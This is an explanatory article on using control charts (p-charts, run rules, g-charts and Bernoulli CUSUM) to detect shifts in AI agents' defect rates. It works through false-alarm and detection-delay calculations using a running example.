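# Control charts and change-point detection for shifts in AI agent error rates

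## What does it mean for an agent's error rate to be stable?

A control chart is a graph of some measure of quality over time, with limits that show how far the measure can move by chance alone. A point outside the limits raises an alarm, and someone looks for a cause. The charts belong to a wider branch of statistics, change-point detection, whose methods decide whether the process behind a series of data changed, and when. Factories have used control charts for about a century, and hospitals use them too. They also suit AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The share of an agent's outputs that are bad varies from day to day, and its operators need to know which changes matter. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that anyone running a language model should treat its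 reliability as a problem of statistical process control, and should ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a given answer is good.

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched the first control chart in an internal memo in 1924. *Quality Control* (1927), a Bell paper, gave manufacturers simple methods for judging from inspection data whether a product varied more than chance explains. Shewhart's chart evaluates each batch of results separately. In 1954 Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up evidence from one batch to the next. In 1959 Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which averages all past results and gives recent ones more weight.

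### How much a stable agent varies

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day. Reviewers check 100 of them, picked at random, so the review fraction (f) is 10%. They mark each output as pass or fail against a written standard, and each failure counts as a defect. The standard has to stay the same, because a reviewer who grows stricter will raise the measured defect rate just as a worsening agent would.

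The defect rate is the probability that an output is defective. A shift is a lasting change in that probability, whether sudden or gradual. The rate is called p0 before a shift and p1 after it, and in this example p0 is 5%. Nobody can observe p0 directly, so reviewers count the defects in 100 outputs each day. That count varies from day to day even while p0 stays the same.

The standard model treats each reviewed output as a trial with two possible results. Reynolds, a statistician at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, gives the usual assumptions: each item is defective with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of defects in n items then follows a binomial distribution, and the observed daily rate has a standard deviation of

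$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. That is large next to a rate of 5%. Under the binomial distribution this perfectly stable agent shows 2% or less on about 12% of days, and 9% or more on about 6% of days. An ordinary month will contain three or four of the good days and about two of the bad ones. A manager who asks what went wrong on a 9% day, or who credits a new prompt for a 2% day, is probably explaining noise.

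Reviewing all 1,000 daily outputs would reduce the noise but not remove it. The daily share of defects would still have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, because p0 is the agent's underlying defect rate and each day's outputs are only a sample of its behavior.

### Common and special causes

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asked his readers to write the letter *a* several times and try to make every copy the same. The copies differ anyway, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and many other small influences act on the hand. Yet one person's letters stay recognisably that person's, within a certain range. Shewhart concluded that "a controlled quality must be a variable quality", and he called a process controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. On a control chart, "in control" likewise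 means that the results vary only as the stable baseline predicts.

Shewhart called the many small influences on a process "chance causes" and the ones an engineer can find and remove "assignable causes." Later writers mostly call them "common causes" and "special causes." For an agent, common causes include which tasks happen to arrive, the randomness in how the model samples its words, and which outputs the reviewers happen to pick, while a broken search tool is a special cause.

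It is hard to judge by eye whether a high defect rate is due to chance, as Shewhart's own data show. He tabulated a year of monthly inspections for two types of telephone apparatus, both of which averaged about 1% defective over the year. In May, 3.01% of the inspected type A units were defective, and in February, 3.03% of the inspected type B units were. Only the type A result fell outside his limits, because it was based on 498 units and the type B result on 99. Fifteen defective units in 498 is about four standard deviations above that product's average, while three in 99 is about two.

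He held that probability theory could help in choosing where to put the limits, but only experience could show that points outside them usually had causes worth finding. His evidence came from about thirty telephone items made in very large numbers. Between 1923–24 and 1926, as engineers traced and removed the causes behind out-of-limit months, the average share of defective units fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other improvements at the factories may explain part of the drop.

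An agent can be in control and still perform badly. An agent that fails 30% of its tasks day after day is in control, and a chart with a 30% baseline will not signal a change. Lowering that failure rate requires a better agent.

### What can shift an agent

An agent has more moving parts than the model at its centre. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, define such a system as one whose behaviour can change with its context, its tools, its base model or its environment, and Xie adds the documents it retrieves, the feedback it takes in and the policies that govern its refusals. For an operator the candidates come down to these:

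- **The model.** A provider replaces or retrains it, sometimes improving one skill at the expense of another.
- **The prompt.** Someone edits the standing instructions, and a line that fixes one kind of task spoils a different kind.
- **The tools.** An outside service changes the format of its replies, or starts to time out.
- **The retrieval data.** The documents that the agent looks things up in go out of date, or someone reorganises them.
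- **The serving infrastructure.** The hardware and software that run the model change or develop faults, which played a part in the published degradations of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.
- **The task mix.** Harder tasks arrive, and the defect rate rises although the agent is the same as before.

Some of these take effect at once and others gradually. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI systems degrade, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn that a gradual decline in performance may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring, whereas an abrupt one shows up as a sharp drop. They also report a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was given the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. We would need to know how often the model changes its answer when asked twice on the same day before treating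 that figure as a shift. Even then, the changed answers would not necessarily be worse.

### The baseline period and the monitoring that follows

Charting has two main stages. In the first, the operator collects past data from a baseline period, checks that the agent was stable throughout it, and uses the data to estimate p0 and set the alarm limits. In the second, the operator compares each new result with those limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, call these Phase I and Phase II, and they complain that researchers neglect Phase I, where most of the learning about a process happens.

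To check the baseline, an operator looks for days with a known special cause, such as an outage of the agent's database, and excludes them. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that removing valid data biases the estimate. An operator who deletes every bad-looking day will set p0 too low and the control limits too tight.

The length of the baseline matters because a small error in estimating p0 can greatly change the false alarm rate. Twenty days at 100 reviews a day gives 2,000 scored outputs and an estimate of p0 with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Suppose the estimate is 5% and the operator raises an alarm on any day with 11 or more defects. If p0 really is 5%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 87 days. If p0 is really 6%, which is unlikely but possible since it is about two standard errors away, false alarms come about once every 27 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues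 say that a chart needs impractically large baseline samples before it performs as well as the textbook formulas predict, so operators have to accept some of this error.

The baseline for a control chart can stay fixed or move along with the agent. Helm and colleagues simulated a small group of agents that questioned one another and stored the answers, and charted a summary of how the group's responses changed. With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts. With a baseline that always covered the latest 200 steps, most of those alarms went away, but the limits also shifted with an agent that turned bad gradually over 800 steps, so the chart largely missed it. Their chart tracked the content of responses, where some change is welcome. The case for a fixed baseline looks stronger for a defect rate, because nobody wants limits that rise along with the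 defects. The operator can still set a new baseline after deliberately changing the agent.

### False alarms and delay

Two numbers describe how an alarm rule performs. ARL0, the average run length in control, is the mean number of outputs reviewed before a false alarm when nothing has changed. ARL1, or the detection delay, is the mean number reviewed from a shift to the alarm. If the operator judges each day's reviews together, both are easier to count in daily batches. In the example, one batch is 100 reviewed outputs.

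For a rule that looks at each day separately the arithmetic is short. Let α be the chance that a day from an unchanged agent sets off the alarm, and β the chance that a day from a shifted agent fails to. Then, as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* sets out,

$$ARL_0 = \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad ARL_1 = \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

Testing at the 5% level is standard for a single experiment, but it fails for daily monitoring because every test carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. An operator who runs the test every morning will get a false alarm every 20 days on average (ARL0 = 1/0.05). The chance of at least one is 30% in the first week and 79% within 30 days, and people stop investigating alarms after a few that turn up nothing. Defect counts are whole numbers, so no alarm threshold in the example gives a risk of exactly 5%. A threshold of 9 or more defects has an α of 6.3% and gives a false alarm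 every 16 days on average, while a threshold of 10 or more has an α of 2.8% and gives one every 35 days.

The obvious fix is a stricter rule, but a stricter rule is slower. Suppose that the defect rate doubles, from 5% to 10%:

| Alarm when 100 daily reviews show | Mean days to a false alarm (rate still 5%) | Mean days to detect the shift (rate now 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more defects | 16 | 1.5 |
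| 11 or more defects | 87 | 2.4 |
| 13 or more defects | 683 | 5.0 |

With the strictest of these rules, the agent makes about 250 extra defects before the alarm, most of them in outputs that nobody reviewed. With the loosest, it makes about 75. Every threshold trades detection delay against false alarms, because a stable error rate and a shifted one can produce the same data. A day with 11 defects is unusual at a rate of 5% and ordinary at 10%, but it can happen at either. A rule that raises an alarm on such a day catches more shifts but also gives more false alarms than a rule that ignores it. The same holds for rules that combine several days, such as CUSUM and EWMA, although a better rule can give a shorter delay for the same ARL0. More data also helps. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course explains that designers usually choose α first, which fixes the limits and therefore β, and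 then change the sample size to improve β.

So the operator has to choose ARL0 by weighing the hour an engineer spends on each false alarm against the harm done by each day of undetected defects. Much research on control charts uses an ARL0 of 200 or 370 points, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise against adopting those figures without thought. With an ARL0 of 370 days, a single chart gives a false alarm about once a year on average. A company that keeps fifty such charts, one for each agent or type of task, should expect a false alarm on at least one of them about every eight days if the charts are independent.

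*KAISEN* (2026) tests a CUSUM monitor on the fairness of clinical risk models. It tries three alarm thresholds across 48 runs but recommends none of them, arguing that a principled choice requires a target ARL0 fixed in advance and calibrated on in-control data from the population where the model will run. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors conversations with language models, states the target differently. Its threshold limits the chance of any alarm in an unchanged conversation, and an alarm counts as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change. A deadline like this may suit an operator who has promised to catch a fault within a week, because a mean delay of five days still leaves some shifts undetected for much longer.

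### Raising an alarm and dating a change

Everything so far concerns online detection, in which data arrive one batch at a time and a rule determines after each batch whether to raise an alarm. Retrospective change-point analysis tests whether a finished series contains a change and estimates where it occurred. It can use results from after the change as well as before, so it usually dates a shift more accurately than the alarm does.

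Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a day for eight days and find 5, 3, 6, 4, 9, 8, 10 and 12 defects. A chart with an alarm threshold of 11 defects a day signals on day 8. To estimate when the rate changed, the analyst splits the series after each day, estimates one defect rate before the split and another after it, and computes how probable the observed counts are under each pair of rates. The best split comes after day 4, with a rate of 4.5% before it and 9.75% after. A split after day 5 makes the observed counts about a quarter as probable, so day 5 is the most likely first day of the higher rate, but this is not certain. If someone edited the prompt on the evening of day 4, that edit is the first thing to check.

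Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that average run lengths have no meaning for a fixed set of data, where the relevant risk is at least one false alarm anywhere in the series. An analyst who looks back over 60 stable days and tests each at the 5% level has a 95% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them.

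## How does a Shewhart chart flag a bad day, and what does it miss?

The Shewhart chart for a defect rate is the p-chart, where the operator plots the share of each day's outputs that are defective. The alarm thresholds of 9, 11 and 13 defects compared earlier were arbitrary, but the p-chart has a formula for choosing a threshold.

### Setting the limits

The limits lie three standard deviations on either side of the baseline:

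$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With p0 at 5% and 100 reviews a day, one standard deviation is 2.18 percentage points and the upper limit is 5% + 6.5% = 11.5%, so a day with 12 or more defects raises an alarm. Some operators plot the count of defects instead of the percentage (an np-chart), which gives the same alarms. If reviewers get through only 50 outputs one day, that day's limit rises to 14.2% because a smaller sample is noisier, and it takes 8 defects to raise an alarm.

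The formula gives a lower limit of −1.5%, but a defect rate can't be negative, so this chart has no lower limit and even a day with no defects raises no alarm. The lower limit would be above zero only if reviewers checked more than 171 outputs a day. Reynolds notes that the main aim is usually to detect an increase, but that a decrease matters to anyone who has to document an improvement. A week with unusually few defects could also mean that the reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

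According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, Shewhart thought the right distance for the control limits depended largely on the cost of searching for causes that don't exist, and he settled on three standard deviations as a reasonable balance. If the plotted values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance, half on each side, which gives one false alarm per 370 points. Defect counts have a longer tail on the high side, so in the example the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.43%, about three times the 0.135% for a normal distribution.

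*Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, offers probability limits as an alternative. The operator picks an acceptable chance of a false alarm, and the software finds the limits that match it. For defect counts the match is only rough, because the threshold must be a whole number. The p-chart's threshold of 12 defects gives a false alarm every 234 days, and the next lower threshold is 11.

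### How long the chart takes to signal

The figure of 234 days comes from the binomial distribution. The chance that an unchanged agent produces 12 or more defects in 100 reviewed outputs is

$$\alpha = \sum_{k=12}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{100-k} \approx 0.0043,$$

so ARL0 is 234 days. The same sum with a higher rate gives the daily chance of detecting a shift, and hence the mean delay. The last column below counts the extra defects among all 1,000 daily outputs, reviewed or not.

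| True defect rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Mean days to an alarm | Extra defects by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 0.43% | 234 | none |
| 6% | 1.7% | 60 | 600 |
| 7.5% | 7.1% | 14 | 350 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.4 | 170 |
| 15% | 84% | 1.2 | 120 |

The chart is good at catching large jumps in the defect rate. If an agent's rate triples, the chart will probably trigger an alarm on the first day. But smaller rises do more total damage because they go unnoticed for much longer.

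The time to an alarm also varies widely around its mean. After a rise to 7.5%, the chart signals within 10 days half the time, but about one time in twenty it takes more than 40. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010) say in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* that practitioners care more about percentiles like these than about the average, because run lengths are so skewed.

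### What the chart throws away

The p-chart is slow to detect small shifts because each day's alarm depends only on that day's count. Suppose reviewers find 9, 10, 11, 9 and 10 defects on five successive days. No count reaches the alarm threshold of 12, so the chart never signals. Yet the total is 49 defects in 500 outputs, where a stable agent would average 25. That is almost five standard deviations above the average, so a chart that pooled the five days would have signalled.

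If an operator pools reviews and plots one point a week, each point draws on 700 reviews, but a tool that breaks on Monday goes unreported until Sunday. We would like a daily chart that also uses data from earlier days, and the oldest way to get one is to add rules about patterns in the points.

### Run rules

Western Electric, which made Bell's telephones, published the best-known set of rules in its 1956 *Statistical Quality Control Handbook*. *Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) lists the four rules, any one of which raises an alarm. The right-hand column applies them to the running example.

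| Rule | High-side version in the example |
|---|---|
| One point beyond three standard deviations | 12 or more defects |
| Two of three successive points beyond two standard deviations | 10 or more on two days out of three |
| Four of five successive points beyond one standard deviation | 8 or more on four days out of five |
| Eight successive points on one side of the centre line | 6 or more on eight days in a row |

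The five bad days above would trigger the second rule on day 3, when the count of 11 follows a count of 10. Each rule also has a low-side version, so the p-chart can signal an improvement even though it has no lower limit. For example, eight days in a row with four defects or fewer would signal an improvement.

In 1984 Lloyd Nelson published a longer list of eight tests, which overlaps with Western Electric's but requires nine points in a row on one side of the centre instead of eight. He added tests for six points in a row that all rise or all fall, fourteen that alternate up and down, and fifteen that all lie within one standard deviation of the centre. The last of these detects too little variation, which for an agent might point to a fault in the reviewing, such as reviewers copying one another's scores. The test for six rising points probably adds little for detecting gradual decline.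 If the defect rate climbs from 5% to 10% over a month, the expected count rises by about one-sixth of a defect a day, while the actual count varies by two or three by chance.

Each added rule gives the chart another way to raise a false alarm when the agent is stable. Champ and Woodall (1987) calculated the size of this effect in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*. Knoth reproduces their figures in the documentation for a statistics package, *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. The table gives the mean number of points to an alarm for normally distributed data with upper and lower control limits. Its last column comes from Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, except the first entry, for which published values range from 92 to 95.

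| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limits only | Plus two of three | Plus four of five | Plus eight in a row | All four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 225 | 166 | 153 | 92–95 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 58 | 34 | 34 | 21 |
| 1 | 44 | 20 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, which in the example is a rise from 5% to about 7.2%, the four rules together cut the detection delay from 44 points to 9, but they also make false alarms four times as frequent. A plain chart with its limits narrowed to about 2.56 standard deviations has the same false alarm rate as the four rules and detects the shift in about 17 points. Most of the saving, from 44 points to 17, therefore comes from tolerating more false alarms. The remaining drop, from 17 to 9, comes from using the pattern of earlier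 days.

The published figures don't apply exactly to defect counts, which are whole numbers with a skewed distribution. An operator who watches only for increases also avoids false alarms on the low side. In the running example, adding only the two-of-three rule on the high side shortens the time between false alarms from 234 days to 187. The time to detect a rise to 7.5% falls from 14 days to 9.9, and the time to detect a rise to 10% falls from 3.4 days to 2.7. The faster detection seems worth the extra false alarms, especially since anyone can apply the rule by eye.

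### One rule instead of four

Champ and Woodall calculated their run lengths with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. Klein (2000), in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, applies the method to a much simpler chart. That chart has one pair of limits, set less than three standard deviations from the center line, and raises an alarm when two successive points fall beyond the same limit.

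A version that watches only for increases shows how the calculation goes. Let q be the chance that a day's count is high, meaning at or above the threshold. Let M be the mean wait for an alarm starting from scratch, and M′ the mean wait when yesterday was high. From scratch, one day passes, and then the operator is either still at the start or has one high day in hand. With one high day in hand, another day passes, and it either completes the pair or sends the operator back to the start. So

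$$M = 1 + (1-q)M + qM', \qquad M' = 1 + (1-q)M,$$

and solving the two equations gives

$$M = \frac{1+q}{q^2}.$$

Suppose the operator raises an alarm after two days in a row with 9 or more defects. A stable agent has a 6.3% chance of reaching 9 defects on any given day, so the average time to a false alarm is 267 days, compared with 234 for the ordinary p-chart. If the defect rate rises to 7.5%, the daily chance is 34% and the rule takes an average of 11.9 days to signal, compared with 14.0 for the p-chart. At a defect rate of 10%, the chance is 68% and the delay is 3.6 days, compared with 3.4. The two-day rule therefore gives fewer false alarms and catches the small shift sooner, but is slightly slower to catch the large one. It also can't signal after a single bad day, however many defects that day has.

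Klein found the same trade-off with normal data. With false alarms held at one per 370 points, the two-in-a-row chart detected a shift of one standard deviation in 26 points, compared with 44 for the plain chart, and it was faster for shifts up to about 2.6 standard deviations. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis tested other variants and likewise found that added complexity helped little. At the false alarm rate of the full Western Electric set, a single three-of-five rule with suitable limits detected the one-standard-deviation shift in 9.3 points, compared with 9.2 for the four rules together.

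*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that run rules in live monitoring could lead to needless searches for causes, and recommends charts that add up or average past results instead. But Klein describes a factory that replaced its run rules with a two-in-a-row rule giving a false alarm about every 92 points, and the published account mentions no trouble from these alarms. Perhaps a false alarm there took a few minutes to check at a machine, while an engineer who has to read through a failed agent's logs may need an afternoon.

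Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen studied how strongly a chart's alarm indicates a real shift. They simulated 60,000 series of normally distributed data, half of them with a lasting shift of two standard deviations. In series of ten points, the three-sigma rule was 28 times as likely to signal when there was a shift as when there was none. Adding rules or lengthening the series made an alarm weaker evidence of a shift, but made the absence of an alarm stronger evidence of stability. They advise choosing the rules deliberately, preferably before collecting data, because someone who picks a rule after seeing the chart can nearly always find one that the data break.

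Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen prefer two rules that Anhøj helped to develop, neither of which needs a standard deviation. One flags an unusually long run on one side of the median, and the other flags unusually few crossings of it. In a series of 24 points, a run of more than eight points or a total of fewer than eight crossings counts as a signal. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports that in simulated series of that length, the rules detected 885 of 1,000 shifts and wrongly flagged 73 of 1,000 stable series. The shifts were two standard deviations in size, and Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen concede that such sudden, lasting shifts in normally distributed data may never happen in practice. The rules seem best suited to a baseline period, when the series has a fixed length and the operator wants to check it for a shift before computing any limits.

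### When defects are rare

The p-chart can also raise far more false alarms than expected when defects are rare, and run rules don't fix this. Suppose an operator tracks only serious defects, such as an agent deleting a customer's file, and these occur in 0.5% of outputs. With 100 reviews a day, the upper limit is 2.6%, so three defects are enough to raise an alarm. For a stable agent, that happens on 1.4% of days, or about once every 71 days. Under a bell curve, it would happen once every 741 days, so the usual three-sigma reasoning underestimates the false alarm rate by a factor of about ten.

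Raising the threshold to four defects increases the time between false alarms to about 600 days, but the chart then takes 54 days on average to detect a doubling of the defect rate, compared with 13 days at a threshold of three. Defect counts are whole numbers, so there is no intermediate threshold. The reviewers also find no defects on 61% of days, so most of the plotted points are zero.

### Counting the good outputs between defects

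When defects are rare, the operator can instead record how many outputs the reviewers check from one defect to the next. Statisticians call a chart of these counts a geometric chart, or g-chart, and hospitals use it for rare events such as certain infections. Manufacturers use a closely related chart, the cumulative count of conforming items, in which the plotted count rises with every good item and returns to zero at each defect. Neither chart needs daily batches, and every defect adds a point.

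Let Y be the number of outputs reviewed after one defect up to and including the next. If each output is defective with probability p, independently of the others, Y follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(Y=k) = (1-p)^{k-1}p, \qquad P(Y \le k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The gap Y has a mean of 1/p, or 200 outputs when p is 0.5%, and a standard deviation of 199.5. Three-sigma limits fail here too, because the lower limit would be far below zero and even the shortest gap could not signal that defects had become more frequent. The operator has to set limits from the probability distribution of Y instead.

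This works well for detecting an improvement. A stable agent has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 1,060 reviews without a serious defect, so a run of that length without one, which takes about eleven days, is good evidence that the defect rate has fallen. The p-chart cannot signal an improvement at all at this defect rate.

Suppose the operator tries to catch a deterioration by raising an alarm whenever a defect comes within five reviews of the last one. For a stable agent, each defect has a 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%, chance of triggering the alarm, so a false alarm comes about once in 40 defects. Defects appear every 200 reviews on average, so that is about 8,080 reviews, or 81 days. If the rate doubles to 1%, the chance per defect rises to 4.9% and the alarm takes about 20 days. The p-chart with a threshold of three took 13 days with only slightly more false alarms, so the simple g-chart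 is worse for this purpose. A single short gap is weak evidence, and the operator again ignores all the earlier gaps.

Counting to the third defect instead of the next one fixes much of this. The operator counts reviews until three defects have appeared, raises an alarm if that took 200 reviews or fewer, and then starts again from zero. When the agent is stable, 8% of counts trigger an alarm and a count averages 600 reviews, so false alarms come about every 75 days. If the defect rate doubles, 32% of counts trigger an alarm and a count averages 300 reviews, so the alarm comes in nine or ten days. This method gives fewer false alarms than the p-chart and detects the doubling sooner, but it still assumes that defects occur independently, and one broken tool can produce several in a row.

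The relative error in estimating p0 is also larger when defects are rare. Twenty baseline days will contain about ten serious defects, so an operator who estimates p0 at 0.5% might easily have an agent whose true rate is 0.7%. The third-defect rule would then give a false alarm every 26 days instead of every 75. Estimating p0 to within 10% of its value (one standard error) takes about 100 defects, which at a 0.5% defect rate means 20,000 reviews, or 200 days.

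## How does a CUSUM chart accumulate evidence of a small shift?

A CUSUM chart keeps a running score from day to day, whereas a p-chart evaluates each day's data separately. The score goes up with every defect and down a little with every good output, and the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Page based the scoring on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald had developed for factory inspection in the 1940s.

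### Wald's test and Page's restart

An inspector can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide between two defect rates, p0 and p1. After each item, the inspector divides the probability of that result under p1 by its probability under p0, and adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If p0 is 5% and p1 is 10%, a defect is twice as probable under p1, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A good item is slightly less probable under p1 (0.90 against 0.95), so it subtracts 0.054.

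The inspector stops and concludes p1 if the total reaches an upper limit, or p0 if it reaches a lower one. Wald's limits are approximately

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad -\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta},$$

where α is the chance of concluding p1 when p0 is true and β is the chance of the opposite mistake. *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* applies these limits to surgeons learning to find a particular lymph node, with an acceptable failure rate of 15%, an unacceptable one of 30%, an α of 5% and a β of 20%. Four failures in a row are enough to reach the upper limit, and nine successes in a row are enough to pass the lower one.

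With the same α and β, an agent would pass Wald's test after 29 good outputs in a row, and the inspector would stop testing. But the agent could break later, so its operator has to keep monitoring it. The operator can't just ignore the lower limit, because the total keeps falling while the agent is stable. After a month of stable performance, the total would be so far below zero that a broken agent would need weeks to bring it back up.

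Page's solution was to restart the test from zero whenever the total would fall below zero. A long good record therefore can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm, and the total never has to rise by more than the threshold to trigger one.

### The chart for pass-or-fail outputs

Let x_t be 1 if output t is defective and 0 if it is good. Two constants describe the evidence:

$$r_1 = -\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}, \qquad r_2 = \ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}.$$

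Each output adds r₂x_t − r₁ to Wald's total. Dividing by r₂ and restarting at zero gives the Bernoulli CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{r_1}{r_2}.$$

For a shift in the defect rate from 5% to 10%, r₁ is 0.054, r₂ is 0.747 and k is 0.072, so a defect adds 0.93 to the score and a good output subtracts 0.07. k is also the break-even defect rate, so the score tends to rise when more than 7.2% of outputs are defective and fall when fewer are.

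Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, cite earlier work showing that a very small change to p1 can make k equal to one divided by a whole number. Here k becomes 1/14, which corresponds to a p1 of 9.8%. Multiplying everything by 14 then gives a chart that anyone can keep by hand: a defect adds 13 points and a good output takes one away. A short run of reviews might go like this:

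| Outputs | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 good | 0 |
| 4 | defect | 13 |
| 5–24 | 20 good | 0 |
| 25 | defect | 13 |
| 26–30 | 5 good | 8 |
| 31 | defect | 21 |
| 32–39 | 8 good | 13 |
| 40 | defect | 26 |
| 41–43 | 3 good | 23 |
| 44 | defect | 36 |

The twenty good outputs after the first defect bring the CUSUM back to zero. The last four defects come close together, so each one adds to what remains of the increase from the one before.

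With a threshold of 110 points, this chart has about the same false alarm rate as the p-chart with its threshold of 12 defects. The p-chart never signals on the five bad days in the earlier example, which had 9, 10, 11, 9 and 10 defects. A day of 100 reviews with d defects raises the CUSUM score by at least 14d − 100 points, so the first three days add at least 26, 40 and 54. These add up to at least 120 points, so the CUSUM signals by the end of day 3.

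### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 110 comes from a Markov chain calculation, a method that Brook and Evans introduced for CUSUM charts in 1972. The score can take only the values 0 to 109 before an alarm. Let M_s be the mean number of further reviews before an alarm when the score is s. For a stable agent,

$$M_s = 1 + 0.95\,M_{s-1} + 0.05\,M_{s+13},$$

where M is zero for any score of 110 or more, and a score of 0 stays at 0 after a good output. That gives 110 equations in 110 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. In matrix form the solution is (I − R)⁻¹**1**, where R holds the probabilities of moving between scores without an alarm and **1** is a column of ones.

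A chart that starts at zero has an ARL0 of about 23,200 reviewed outputs, or 232 days. The same equations give the detection delays when solved with other defect rates.

| True defect rate | CUSUM, mean days to an alarm | p-chart, mean days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 232 | 234 |
| 6% | 38 | 60 |
| 7.5% | 7.6 | 14 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM nearly halves the delay in detecting a rise to 7.5%, but it saves little time on a rise to 15%, which the p-chart detects quickly. The delays in the table are for a score updated after every review. An operator who checks the score only at the end of each day detects a shift about half a day later on average, which is enough to cancel the CUSUM's advantage for the largest shifts.

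Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed the Bernoulli CUSUM in 1999, likewise found that it detected shifts substantially faster than a p-chart and did better than a CUSUM of batch results. They used both exact Markov chains and a simpler approximation, which treats the score as moving randomly and continuously and then corrects for its jumps.

A third method is simulation. A program generates many streams of outputs with a 5% defect rate, runs the chart on each, and averages the time to a false alarm. With ten thousand streams, this average estimates ARL0 to within about 1%. Simulation is slower than solving the equations, but it also works for charts too complicated for a Markov chain.

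The operator can set the CUSUM threshold finely. Raising it from 110 to 111 points increases ARL0 by about 5%, whereas raising the p-chart's threshold from 11 to 12 defects increases its ARL0 from 87 to 234 days.

*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing a threshold by limiting the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period. With the threshold at 110, a stable agent has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a threshold of 149, which makes false alarms more than seven times rarer but raises the mean delay for a shift to 10% from 2.4 days to 3.4.

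### Why false alarms fall so fast

Two formulas show why the trade is so favourable. Let h be the threshold in log-likelihood units, the units of Wald's original total. Each point on the example chart is worth 0.0516 of these units, so 110 points make an h of 5.67. Then approximately

$$ARL_0 = \frac{e^h - h - 1}{I_0}, \qquad ARL_1 = \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{I_1}.$$

ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

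I₀ and I₁ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. I₁ is the average evidence for the shift that one output provides after the rate has changed, and I₀ is the average evidence against a shift that one output provides while the agent is stable. The evidence from one output is r₂x_t − r₁, and x_t averages p1 after the shift and p0 before it, so

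$$I_1 = r_2\,p_1 - r_1, \qquad I_0 = r_1 - r_2\,p_0.$$

For error rates of 5% and 9.8%, I₀ is 0.0155 and I₁ is 0.0190. A single output provides very little evidence, so the chart needs hundreds of them.

The ARL0 formula can be derived from the score W, measured in log-likelihood units. While the agent is stable, W falls by I₀ per output on average. The likelihood ratio, e^W, stays the same on average, because each output multiplies it by a ratio that averages exactly 1 under p0. So e^W − W rises by I₀ per output on average. Restarts at zero hardly affect it, since the curve e^W − W is flat there. It starts at 1 and reaches e^h − h at the alarm, so the mean number of outputs before the alarm is (e^h − h − 1)/I₀. After a shift, the same argument applied to e^(−W) + W gives ARL1.

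The formulas are inexact because their derivation assumes that the score stops exactly at the threshold, whereas a defect adds 13 points at once and usually carries the score past it. For the example chart, the formulas give an ARL0 of 18,400 outputs, compared with an exact value of 23,200, and a delay of 246 outputs for a shift to 9.8%, compared with an exact value of 259. The error in ARL0 can be larger. For a chart tuned to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, the formula gives an ARL0 of about 21,300, while *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* reports an exact value of 29,249.

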